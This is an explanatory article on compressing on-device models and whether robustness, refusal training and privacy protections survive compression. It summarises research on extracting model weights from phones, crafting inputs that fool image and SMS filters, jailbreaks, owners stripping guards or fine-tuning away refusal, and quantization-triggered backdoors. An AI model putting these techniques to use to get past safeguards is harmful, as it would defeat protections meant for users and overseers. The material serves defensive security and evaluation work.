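# Compressing on-device AI models while keeping their robustness, refusal and privacy protections

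## Compression, defences and the two ways of combining them

Model compression means making a trained machine-learning model smaller or reducing the computation needed to run it. A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Language models that now run on phones typically have up to a few billion weights. To fit a model into a phone's memory, engineers remove some of its weights, store the weights less precisely, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. Each of these methods changes the network's behaviour a little. Developers also give models protections, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime, and often test these protections before compressing the model.

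The model that somebody evaluated is rarely the file that runs on the phone. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) describes how this commonly happens with chat models. A developer evaluates the original, somebody (often a third party) makes a 4-bit copy with a single command, and whoever checks the copy usually checks only its capability. Android developers face a similar gap. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) invited them in April 2026 to write code for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, because the same code would later work on phones with Gemini Nano 4, which Google builds on Gemma 4. An app developer who tests against Gemma 4 has therefore tested a close relative of the model users will have. Capability benchmarks do not fill the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* measures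 speed and memory on files of 4 bits or fewer, but its five quality tests cover tool calling, instruction following, knowledge, science and mathematics, not refusal.

A build is a specific compressed file of a model, defined by its format, its bit width, the software that produced it and that software's settings. Two builds of the same model can be the same size but behave differently, so approving "the 4-bit version" means little without specifying the build.

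### How compression works

Pruning removes weights. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the task as a search for a binary mask. Let $\theta$ be the network's $p$ weights and let $s_r$ be the sparsity, the share of weights to remove, so that $k = \lfloor p(1-s_r) \rfloor$ weights survive. The mask $m$ holds a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each that goes:

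$$m^* \in \underset{\|m\|_0 \le k}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, $\odot$ multiplies weights and mask entry by entry, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the network's answer for input $x_i$ departs from the correct label $y_i$. Nobody solves this problem exactly, because even a network of 100 weights has about $10^{29}$ masks that keep half of them. Practical methods use a rule instead, the oldest of which is to delete the weights closest to zero. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, which loses less accuracy at a given sparsity but makes the network only a little faster on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning deletes whole filters, neurons or layers, so the network itself becomes smaller.

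Quantization keeps the weights and stores each in fewer bits, by rounding it to one of a small set of values. The formula in the technical report on Apple's 2025 phone model, from Apple (2025), is a typical one:

$$\tilde{w} = s \cdot \big(\mathrm{clamp}(\lfloor w/s + z \rceil,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}) - z\big)$$

The scale $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values, the zero point $z$ shifts the grid, $\lfloor\cdot\rceil$ rounds to the nearest integer, and the clamp forces that integer into the range the bits can hold. Four bits hold sixteen integers, 0 to 15. With $s = 0.1$ and $z = 7$, these represent the values from −0.7 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.337 gives $3.37 + 7 = 10.37$, which rounds to 10, and the phone computes with $0.1 \times (10 - 7) = 0.3$. The error is 0.037, and rounding moves a weight inside the range by at most 0.05. The error has no such limit for weights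 outside the range. For example, the clamp turns a weight of 1.2 into 0.8.

That makes the scale hard to choose, because a wide grid covers the rare large weights but rounds all the others coarsely. Software therefore splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. In Kaya's main format, 64 weights share a scale and an offset, which brings the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight. Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each and about 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits, and that difference largely determines what a phone can run. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones supported models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters (another word for weights) at 4 bits by 2026. Some companies use far fewer bits. The startup PrismML says it cut a 27.8-billion-parameter model from about 54 GB to as little as 3.9 GB, according to Quartz's *PrismML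 says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*. That is roughly 1.1 bits per weight.

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model's weights using at most a small calibration dataset and no full retraining. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while training continues, so that the weights can adapt to it. Because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, its slope can't guide training, so Apple used a standard approximation that ignores the rounding when computing weight updates. Apple also made the rounding scale trainable. With small adapters added to recover some of the lost quality, the 2-bit version scored 64.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 67.8 for the 16-bit original. In June 2026, Apple again named quantization-aware training as the compression method for its next generation of models, which includes phone models with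 3 billion and 20 billion parameters.

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, usually by matching the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Apple trained its roughly 3-billion-parameter phone model on about 14 trillion tokens (word fragments), used one trillion more to expand it into a larger teacher, and then redid the last tenth of the small model's training with the teacher's outputs as a target. Apple then fine-tuned the small model, trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and applied the 2-bit rounding. A shipping model can thus be compressed both before and after its developer trains it to behave, which the simplified diagrams in research papers don't show.

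Three names recur in chat-model builds: GGUF, which is a file format, and GPTQ and AWQ, which are rounding methods. The ggml project's specification describes GGUF as a single file that holds the weights, in any of several encodings, and everything else needed to load them, with an optional field for the name of whoever did the quantizing. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights of a layer in turn and adjusts those still unrounded to offset the error. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) scales up the most important weights before rounding and scales their inputs down to match.

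On the grid above, AWQ would double the weight 0.337 to 0.674, round it to 0.7, and halve the result to 0.35. The error is 0.013, compared with 0.037 for plain rounding. Lin and colleagues judged a weight's importance by the size of the inputs it multiplies. On OPT-6.7B, an older language model, plain 3-bit rounding raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the most important 1% of weight channels lowered it to 11.92 with the same number of bits. How a build rounds can therefore matter as much as how many bits it uses, a point that comes up again in the discussion of refusal.

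### Three protections

Resistance to adversarial inputs is the oldest of the three protections in this literature. An attacker makes a classifier give a wrong answer by adding a small perturbation to an image, often one too small for a person to notice. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is stricter and counts only inputs for which a proof shows that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the correct prediction.

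The standard defence is adversarial training, which solves a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that increases the loss most, among those whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets an attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training code approximates the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and then moves the result back into the permitted range if it has left it. With ten such steps, each weight update takes about eleven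 times as much computation as in ordinary training. The defence also depends on the quality of the inner search, because a model trained against a weak attack can remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

Refusal of harmful requests is a looser kind of protection, with no agreed perturbation budget and no proof. Developers train a chat model on examples and on human or automated ratings until it declines requests such as writing instructions for a weapon. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a stated test. A model that refuses everything would score zero, the best possible result, so evaluations also need to report the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

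Privacy of training data concerns the people whose records went into the model. It is easy to confuse with the privacy that on-device AI advertises, which is that a user's own messages stay on the phone. A model can keep every message local and still reveal something about the data behind it. Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Differential privacy is a guarantee against such inferences. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ is a stronger guarantee. (By convention the letter is the same as in adversarial training; the quantities have nothing to do with each other.)

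### Timing and objective

Someone who needs a small model with one of these protections can go about it in two ways. In a sequential pipeline the compression step optimises size and ordinary accuracy only, and the developer adds the defence before or after it. In joint optimisation the objective that guides compression also contains a term or a constraint for the defence. If $C$ is the set of models small enough for the device, a simple version is

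$$\text{sequential: } \min_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(c) \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \min_{c \in C} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(c) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(c)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures ordinary performance, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}$ measures failure of the defence, and $\lambda$ sets how much the defence counts.

GPTQ is a clear example of a sequential step. For each layer with weights $W$ and inputs $X$ from a small calibration set, it searches for rounded weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise $\|WX - \widehat{W}X\|_2^2$, the squared change in the layer's output. This objective has no term for refusal, even when GPTQ is applied to a chat model with careful safety training.

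It is tempting to read "sequential" and "joint" as statements about timing, with joint meaning "all at once". But when a method compresses and what it optimises while compressing are separate matters. Piras and colleagues make the same separation in their survey of 26 methods for pruning robust networks, which they sort by when each method prunes and by how it picks the weights. By their table fifteen prune after training, six before and five during. HYDRA, one of the fifteen, starts from a finished, adversarially trained network. It attaches an importance score to every weight, adjusts the scores to lower the adversarial loss of the network that remains, and keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores. As *HYDRA* (2020) puts the idea, the robust training objective goes into the pruning strategy itself. In symbols, the mask problem above acquires the inner maximisation of adversarial training:

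$$m^* \in \underset{\|m\|_0 \le k}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

HYDRA is therefore late in timing and joint in objective. Deleting the smallest weights of the same adversarially trained network would happen at the same stage, but the procedure would be sequential. Pruning during ordinary training is also sequential if the developer uses only clean accuracy as a guide and adds a defence afterwards.

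Suppose we must prune one of two weights from a network. Removing weight A raises the ordinary loss by 0.01 and the adversarial loss by 0.40, while removing weight B raises them by 0.03 and 0.05. A rule based on ordinary loss removes A. A joint rule with $\lambda = 1$ adds the two increases, giving 0.41 for A and 0.08 for B, so it removes B. In the sequential case, later retraining can adjust only the remaining weights, which no longer include A.

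Some methods are hard to classify as sequential or joint. FlyingBird, another entry in the survey, is barely joint. It deletes the smallest weights, as a sequential method might, but it does so during adversarial training and restores deleted weights where the gradient of the adversarial loss is largest, so the defence helps decide which weights remain. Apple's 2-bit training may also be joint with respect to refusal. It follows the same stages as the original training, with fewer iterations. If those stages include examples of refusal, training adapts the weights to rounding partly to preserve refusal, which makes the procedure joint in that respect even if nobody intended it.

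### Four arrangements

Sequential pipelines come in three orders, which with joint optimisation makes four arrangements to compare.

Compressing first and defending second lets the developer fit the defence to the exact weights that will ship, so no later step can damage it. Training a small model also takes less computation than training a large one. However, Piras and colleagues point out that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, which a network with fewer weights has more trouble representing. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes two studies in which pruned networks were much more robust than compact networks of similar size. Both studies built robustness into the pruning, though, so they are weaker evidence against pruning first and defending second than against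 starting with a small network. Quantization adds another difficulty because rounding can erase small updates. On the grid above, an update that moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32 is lost when the weight is rounded again. One solution is to freeze the rounded weights and train a small adapter at higher precision beside them, as Apple did to recover quality.

*Defend, then compress* is the default order when someone downloads a chat model and quantizes it. Compression takes little compute; Frantar and colleagues quantized models of about 175 billion parameters in roughly four GPU hours. The developer also needs to apply the defence only once, to a large model with spare capacity, and can then derive a build for each device. This may be sufficient, because a compressed model that computes almost exactly what the original did should keep all its behaviours, including ones nobody thought to list.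 Differential privacy provably survives, because its guarantee holds after any later step that does not touch the training data again. Whether refusal and robustness survive depends on how closely the two models match, and on which inputs. Calibrating on ordinary text constrains a layer's output on ordinary text, but attackers use other kinds of input. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) concludes from its tests of quantized chat models that approving a build on output quality is insufficient and that safety needs direct testing.

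*Defend, compress, retrain.* Retraining with the defence can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, and it is the conventional pipeline in pruning research. Pavlitska and colleagues say that omitting the retraining strongly weakens robustness, but their evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. It rests partly on two studies that found pruning beneficial and happened to retrain, neither of which tested against PGD. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a later experiment that points the other way, in which whole structures were pruned from an adversarially trained image classifier before it was fine-tuned. Robustness fell much faster relative to clean accuracy after fine-tuning than before it, even when the fine-tuning was itself adversarial. Retraining also requires the training data, which third parties who make builds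 rarely have, and for a differentially private model, another pass over that data causes further privacy loss.

Joint optimisation searches the whole set $C$, and a sequential pipeline, whatever its order, ends with a model in that set. The best joint solution therefore cannot score worse on the joint objective than the sequential result. This is true by definition, and it is the strongest general reason to expect joint methods to win. In practice, though, no one finds the best solution for a real network, and a search that balances two goals under a size limit may get stuck where two simpler searches would not. The guarantee also covers only the loss in the formula, which for robustness means the attack used in training and the chosen value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so a joint method offers a range of trade-offs. The ones worth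 considering form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Differences in computation complicate the comparison further. Joint methods tend to use more computation with the defence switched on, and a pipeline without retraining is a weak baseline. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) introduced ATMC, which minimises the adversarial loss under a single size constraint covering pruning, quantization and factorization (replacing a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones). According to Pavlitska and colleagues, its baselines included networks that had undergone adversarial training and pruning, both with and without subsequent adversarial retraining. Any claim that joint optimisation is better needs a comparison with the retrained networks, because otherwise the gain might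 come from the extra training.

Some protections fit a joint objective better than others. For adversarial robustness, the min-max formula gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}$ directly. For refusal, a developer has to build a stand-in, such as the change in the model's replies to a fixed list of harmful requests, and it may not carry over to requests outside the list. Differential privacy does not fit a joint objective at all, because it is a property of the procedure that produced the weights. Two identical weight files can differ in whether they have it, so no penalty computed from the weights can enforce it. Combining compression with this defence therefore requires designing a private procedure whose output is already small.

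## Deciding what an on-device model must withstand

Developers need to specify which attacker a defence is meant to stop. Adversarial training assumes a perturbation budget, and an attack's success rate depends on who the attacker is and how hard they try. A cloud provider can be vague about the attacker because it keeps the weights, sees the requests and can replace the model quickly. A developer who ships the model to phones gives up most of that control.

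### What changes on the user's device

The largest change from a cloud model is that the attacker can have the model file. PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Someone attacking a cloud model has to estimate that gradient from the answers to many queries, but an attacker with the weights can compute it directly, and nobody counts the attempts. Quantization doesn't prevent this, because the phone needs the scale and zero point to use the stored integers. On the grid used earlier, anyone who reads the integer 10 can recover 0.3, the value the phone computes with. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, rebuilt a quantized image filter this way and saw no significant difference between the quantized and rebuilt versions.

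Encrypting the model file helps only partly, because an app has to decrypt the model to run it. *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that attackers can then take the weights from memory, and proposes running the language model inside Arm TrustZone, a hardware-isolated part of the processor. The model's answers remain visible even then, and in *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used carefully designed queries to recover a substantial part of the behaviour of 8-bit and 4-bit Qwen models.

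A cloud provider can also screen requests with a second model and suspend an account that sends a hundred variants of the same request. According to *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), quantized chat models on edge devices (phones and other hardware outside data centres) typically run without auxiliary safety models or server-side monitoring. This is more true of models people install themselves than of Apple's, which come with filters.

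How fast a patch arrives depends on how the model was delivered. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,137 model files and components from Apple's operating systems. Some models download separately, but those built into the system change only with a system update. Of six SMS-filter files on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, four were identical to files still present in iOS 26.1. An attack on one of those four would have kept working across all those releases, though an old file isn't necessarily flawed. A GGUF file published by a third party may have no update channel.

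Finally, users tend to get the same model file. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 models in one format and found that the iPad and iPhone versions of each were identical, so an attacker can prepare an input on one device and expect it to work on the other. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) extends this concern to devices whose models the attacker cannot read, because a model taken from one device can help the attacker prepare attacks on them.

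### How often attackers can get the model

Most of the counts are several years old and concern small classifiers in Android apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 apps from the US and Chinese markets and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% left their models unprotected, and the researchers extracted models from 66% of the rest, so about four in five had models that were either unprotected or extractable.

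Attacks on the extracted models also succeeded often. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, fooled all ten apps they tried by finding public models similar to the apps' own. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, succeeded with a more general version of the approach on 38 of 53 apps (72%). That rate is not an estimate for apps in general, because all 53 had adapted an existing model to a new task, which the attack exploits.

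Later extraction studies report more varied success rates. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, describes a tool called DeMistify that could reuse the models of 1,250 of 1,511 apps. It also describes a large-scale study in which techniques that read models from memory or from side channels, such as power use, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. The success rate depends on which apps and techniques a study includes. This variation hardly matters for a widely used model, because one successful extraction is enough to expose it.

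Two recent studies examined Google's and Apple's own models. Guyomard and two colleagues, all of whom work for the company Skyld AI, studied SafetyCore, a Google service that blurs suspected nudity in Google Messages. They extracted its model and altered three harmless images so that a phone blurred them. They say explicit images can be altered to pass the filter in the same way, but for ethical reasons they show no example. Three images are enough to show that the attack is possible, but too few to show how often it succeeds. Agyemang and colleagues studied Apple's models and could read the weights of 368 of the 1,137 items in plain form. The other 769 were not necessarily protected, as the researchers recognised no encryption in any of the weight formats they found.

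### The user, the outsider and the owner

**The ordinary user** types requests but doesn't modify the system. Some requests will be harmful, and some users will paste in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal) that they found online. Refusal training helps here, as does a guard model, a small classifier that checks requests or replies, but both can also block harmless requests.

**The outsider** attacks someone else's device or data, most simply by sending something that the victim's model will read. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, treats attacker control over the input as a strong and less practical assumption, because users normally decide what the model sees. That is reasonable for an app that examines photos of the user's own skin, but much less so for a spam filter, which reads what strangers send.

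Adversarial robustness is the relevant protection against such a sender, but it does not always require adversarial training. In tests by Agyemang and colleagues, one of Apple's SMS filters classified all 20 messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters changed its label on 13 of them. Stripping those characters before classification would be a simple fix. No equivalent clean-up removes every small perturbation from an image, so adversarial training matters more there. Agyemang and colleagues also found that the SMS filters labelled eight or nine out of ten unmanipulated phishing messages as "transactional", because the filters were built to sort promotions from other messages, not to catch fraud. Neither stripping characters nor adversarial training would fix that problem.

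An outsider may instead want to know whose records the developer trained on. An attacker who has the model file can run membership inference with no query limit and compute the exact loss on any candidate record. The meaningful defences are to keep personal records out of training or to train with differential privacy, and the developer has to do either before the file exists. Adapters trained on the phone need the same attention. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue that a small adapter concentrates whatever was new in the local data into a file of a few megabytes.

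Outsiders can also tamper with the model. Agyemang and colleagues overwrote 16 bytes in a model that helps choose suggestions, which flipped its output on seven of eight test inputs. They needed a virtual iPhone with the system's restrictions removed, and a restart undid the change. Training cannot protect weights that somebody else rewrites, so defending against this requires protected storage and signature checks. It is easier to tamper with a model through the supply chain. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies models whose malicious behaviour depends on quantization, so checks on the full-precision original can miss it. A developer therefore has to test the exact build that will ship and know who made it.

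**The owner of the device** can do everything above to their own copy and, if the model is open, can also retrain the weights, delete the guard or load a different build. Refusal training offers little protection, since further training can undo it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* warns that even well-meant local fine-tuning can gradually erode it. Hardware isolation makes the weights harder to reach on a locked phone but can't protect weights that anyone can download. The remaining defense is to leave the dangerous capability out of the on-device model, by filtering the training data or keeping the feature on a server.

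Whether the owner is an adversary depends on the product. SafetyCore protects the person holding the phone, who has little reason to defeat it. In a parental-control app, the same classifier would have to withstand a child who wants to get around it and has physical access to the phone and hours to try.

### What the makers report

Apple gives the most detail about compression. Its 2025 phone model uses 2 bits for most weights, 4 bits for the embedding table (which turns tokens into numbers) and 8 bits for the cache that stores earlier parts of the conversation. After compression, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 85.1 to 82.3, in addition to the MMLU loss described earlier. The larger server model, at about 3.6 bits per weight, lost less than a point on MMLU and gained about one point on IFEval.

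Apple also describes protecting the model with safety training, guardrail models that intercept harmful prompts, and special handling for a list of terms. It sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, and it assessed both the foundation models and each feature before deployment. However, Apple doesn't give safety scores from before and after compression or say which version the safety evaluators used, though it does mark which of its human *quality* comparisons used the compressed phone model. The feature tests may well have run on the shipping build, but readers can't confirm this from the report.

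The 2026 announcement gives less detail. Apple doesn't state a bit width for the new models. It says it used language-specific guardrails and human red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), and reports "significant progress" on responsible AI without giving figures. The 20-billion-parameter phone model also raises a new testing problem. It activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, with the number fixed for each use and the selection depending on the prompt, so a refusal score measured with one number of active parameters may not hold with another.

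Other makers use different methods. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Meta quantized its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models once with quantization-aware training and adapters, and once with SpinQuant, a post-training method that rotates the weight matrices to suppress extreme values. Safety tests of one build do not cover the other. Google's SafetyCore filter stores 8-bit weights. An app developer's tests on Gemma 4 remain indirect evidence about Gemini Nano 4, for the reason given earlier.

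A guard model also has to fit on the device. The guard in MOMAT uses a detector with about a million parameters, but it relies on a separate 0.3-billion-parameter model to encode each prompt. At 16 bits per parameter, that encoder would take about 0.6 GB, roughly a third of the space a 3-billion-parameter assistant takes at 4.5 bits. A developer may want to compress the guard too, in which case it needs the same tests as any other compressed classifier.

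### From threats to a specification

*Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a recent paper, tries to connect hardware limits to security. It describes three "walls": memory, attention (whose resource use grows with the square of the text's length), and computation. Developers who hit one compress the model, split it between devices or train small adapters instead of the whole model, and the paper pairs each response with threats and countermeasures. For quantization, it recommends quantization-aware training and memory that detects flipped bits, since one flipped bit can change the sign of a 4-bit weight. For pruning, it recommends joint optimisation, which adds a safety loss to the rule that selects weights. The reasoning is that refusal accounts for a small part of the language-modelling objective, so an ordinary pruning rule may remove the weights behind it. This is plausible, but it rests on earlier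 research into how networks represent refusal and doesn't establish that joint optimisation works better.

The memory estimate is useful in practice. The paper uses one bit width throughout; with separate widths for weights ($b_w$) and cache ($b_c$), as in Apple's model, it becomes

$$M = \Omega \left( \frac{P\, b_w}{8} + 2\, L\, H\, d\, S\, \frac{b_c}{8} \right)$$

for a single conversation. $P$ is the number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $H$ the number of attention heads whose keys and values the phone stores, $d$ the size of each head and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. $\Omega$, between 1.15 and 1.25, allows for the running software. Take 3 billion parameters at 4.5 bits, 28 layers, 8 heads of size 128, and 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit cache. The weights need 1.7 GB and the cache 0.47 GB, and with $\Omega = 1.2$ the total is 2.6 GB.

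The paper gives 100 milliseconds per token as an example latency limit for real-time use. It calculates the time from the processor's arithmetic speed, although it also says that memory bandwidth limits text generation. Estimating the time from bandwidth is simpler, because a dense model reads all its weights for each token. On a phone that reads 50 GB per second, the 16-bit version (6 GB) needs at least 120 milliseconds per token and the 4.5-bit version about 34, so the model must be compressed to meet the limit.

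The paper then calls a deployment secure only if it meets the memory, latency and text-length limits without "unsafe optimizations". This definition could exclude a compressed model that keeps its protections and accept an uncompressed one that never had them. The paper also measures security in a composite score for comparing candidates, but a specification needs a separate minimum for each protection. Suppose a company wants to add an image filter and the assistant above, with a guard, to a messaging app. The numbers below are illustrative.

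| Property | Requirement | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | At most 3.5 GB, including the guard, at 4,096 tokens | None |
| Latency | At most 100 ms per token on the slowest supported phone | None |
| Image filter | Clean accuracy at least 90%; robust accuracy at least 60% at $\epsilon = 4/255$ | A sender who has the weights |
| Refusal | Attack success rate at most 5% on plain requests and 15% with published jailbreaks, and at most 2 points above the original model; at most 3% of harmless requests refused | A user who changes nothing |
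| Privacy | No personal records in training, or differential privacy with $\epsilon \le 2$ | Anyone who has the file |

Under the basic form of differential privacy, the privacy limit means that an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most $e^2 \times 1\%$, or about 7.4%, of members. The refusal row leaves out the owner who alters the weights, because an attack success rate measured on the intact model would not apply to them. If that owner could do serious harm with the model, the company has to decide how to handle that risk before it starts compressing.

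The robust accuracy figure needs the most care because the protection it represents depends on the sender's goal. At 60%, the filter stops about six attacks in ten when the sender must get one particular image past it. But a sender who only needs *some* image to get through can try several on their own copy of the filter and send one that works. If the filter resists each image independently with probability 0.6, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%.

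## How compression changes a classifier's resistance to adversarial inputs

Suppose the full-size version of the messaging app's image filter reaches its required 60% robust accuracy, and the developer then compresses it. The compressed version may keep the original's weaknesses, so that the same altered images fool both. Compression may also worsen those weaknesses, so that smaller perturbations are enough to fool the filter, or remove some of them by changing the weights. Researchers have reported all three outcomes. Much of the disagreement arises because they used different kinds of compression and attacks of very different strength.

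Two kinds of test help distinguish the ways compression can affect robustness. A direct attack computes a perturbation on the compressed model and applies it to that same model, which measures how vulnerable the model is. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on either the original or the compressed model and applies it to the other, which shows how many weaknesses they share.

### How prunable weights create sensitive directions

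*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Şimşekli, Ribeiro and Birdal, gives a theoretical reason to expect harm from structured compression. It concerns compressibility, a property that weights have before anyone removes them. A list of numbers is compressible if a few large entries make up nearly all of its total. If $\theta_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of a list $\theta$ and sets the rest to zero, the share lost is

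$$\tau = \frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_1}{\|\theta\|_1}$$

and the list is compressible when $\tau$ is small for a small $k$.

The theory applies this definition to two lists of numbers for each layer. For neuron-level compressibility, each entry is the sum of the absolute weights feeding one neuron. If a few neurons have much larger sums than the rest, a developer can prune the others. For spectral compressibility, the entries are the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. If most of them are small, a developer can drop the directions with small values and store the layer as a product of two smaller matrices.

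Suppose layer A stretches each of two directions by 5, while layer B stretches one by 7 and the other by 1. Both layers have the same sum of squared weights, because that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values (the stretch factors), and $5^2 + 5^2 = 7^2 + 1^2 = 50$. An input of length 1 that lies equally along both directions leaves either layer with length 5. If an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.1, layer A stretches it to 0.5 whatever its direction, but in layer B the attacker can choose the first direction and get 0.7. If the input instead lies entirely along B's weaker direction, it leaves the layer with length 1, so the stretched perturbation is 70% as long as the signal.

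Layer B is also easier to compress. Dropping its weaker direction removes an eighth of the sum of its singular values, while dropping either direction of layer A removes half. Compressing B this way keeps the factor of 7, and so keeps the sensitive direction. Concentrating a layer's weight in one direction can make its largest factor at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a balanced layer with the same total weight when there are two directions, and at most 20 times when there are 400.

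The paper's bound on the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ expresses this in general:

$$\sigma_1 \;\le\; \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

Here $h$ is the number of directions, $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the $k$ kept values are, with $\sigma_k = (1-\beta)\,\sigma_1$. For a given total weight, the upper bound rises when fewer directions hold more of the total and when those directions are more unequal. With $k = 1$, the upper bound is 5 for layer A and 8.75 for layer B, while the true values are 5 and 7.

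Multiplying the ceilings of all layers limits how far the whole network can stretch a perturbation. That product is too pessimistic, because a perturbation amplified by one layer may emerge in a direction that the next layer mostly ignores. The paper therefore adds an alignment factor $A_l$ of at most 1 for each pair of neighbouring layers. With $\lambda$ layers, this gives

$$\hat{L} = \prod_{l=1}^{\lambda} \frac{1-\tau_l}{1-\beta_l} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k_l} \cdot \|W^l\|_F \;\prod_{l=1}^{\lambda-1} A_l, \qquad F^{\text{adv}} \le F + \epsilon\, \hat{L}\, \|C\|_2$$

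where $F$ is the ordinary loss, $F^{\text{adv}}$ the loss under an attack of size $\epsilon$, and $C$ the weights of the final classifying layer. The second inequality holds for two-class problems with the usual logistic loss.

An upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same, so the inequality doesn't prove that compressible networks are less robust. The paper also proves a lower bound for single layers (6.96 for layer B) but not for whole networks, so the case for the theory depends on experiments. In a small network with two hidden layers, the upper bound was roughly ten times too high, but it correlated closely (0.947) with the measured difference between adversarial and ordinary loss as the rank of the layers varied.

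### Experiments on compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues used training penalties to make networks more or less compressible, and mostly compared them before pruning, to separate the effect of compressibility from the damage that pruning does. In one test they fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, on photographs of house numbers while penalising it for spreading weight over many neurons. The attack could change each colour value by only 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty reduced robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3% but clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed most of the harm.

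Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but networks with more compressible weights remained less robust than the others. The researchers then pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks (a standard image classifier with 18 layers), one trained to be compressible and one ordinary. No pruned version of the compressible network beat the unpruned ordinary network on either clean or robust accuracy. However, the ordinary network deteriorated much faster as they removed more filters. This is consistent with layers A and B, since spreading weight evenly makes a network harder to attack but also harder to prune. Skipping the penalty therefore doesn't solve the problem for a developer who needs a much smaller network.

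Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier on many different images. An attacker could reuse such a pattern without computing a new attack for each photo. Increasing the overall size of the weights also lowered robustness, but did not make networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations. The vulnerability persisted when the researchers trained a compressible network on one set of images, froze it and added a new final layer for another task. An app developer who adapts somebody else's compact image model may therefore inherit this vulnerability.

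### Why some studies found that pruning helps

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion. They removed filters from a ResNet56 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), again without adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack rose from 21.60% to 25.28%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.60 points. The change varied by network, with MobileNetV2 gaining 0.64 points and VGG16 losing 2.21.

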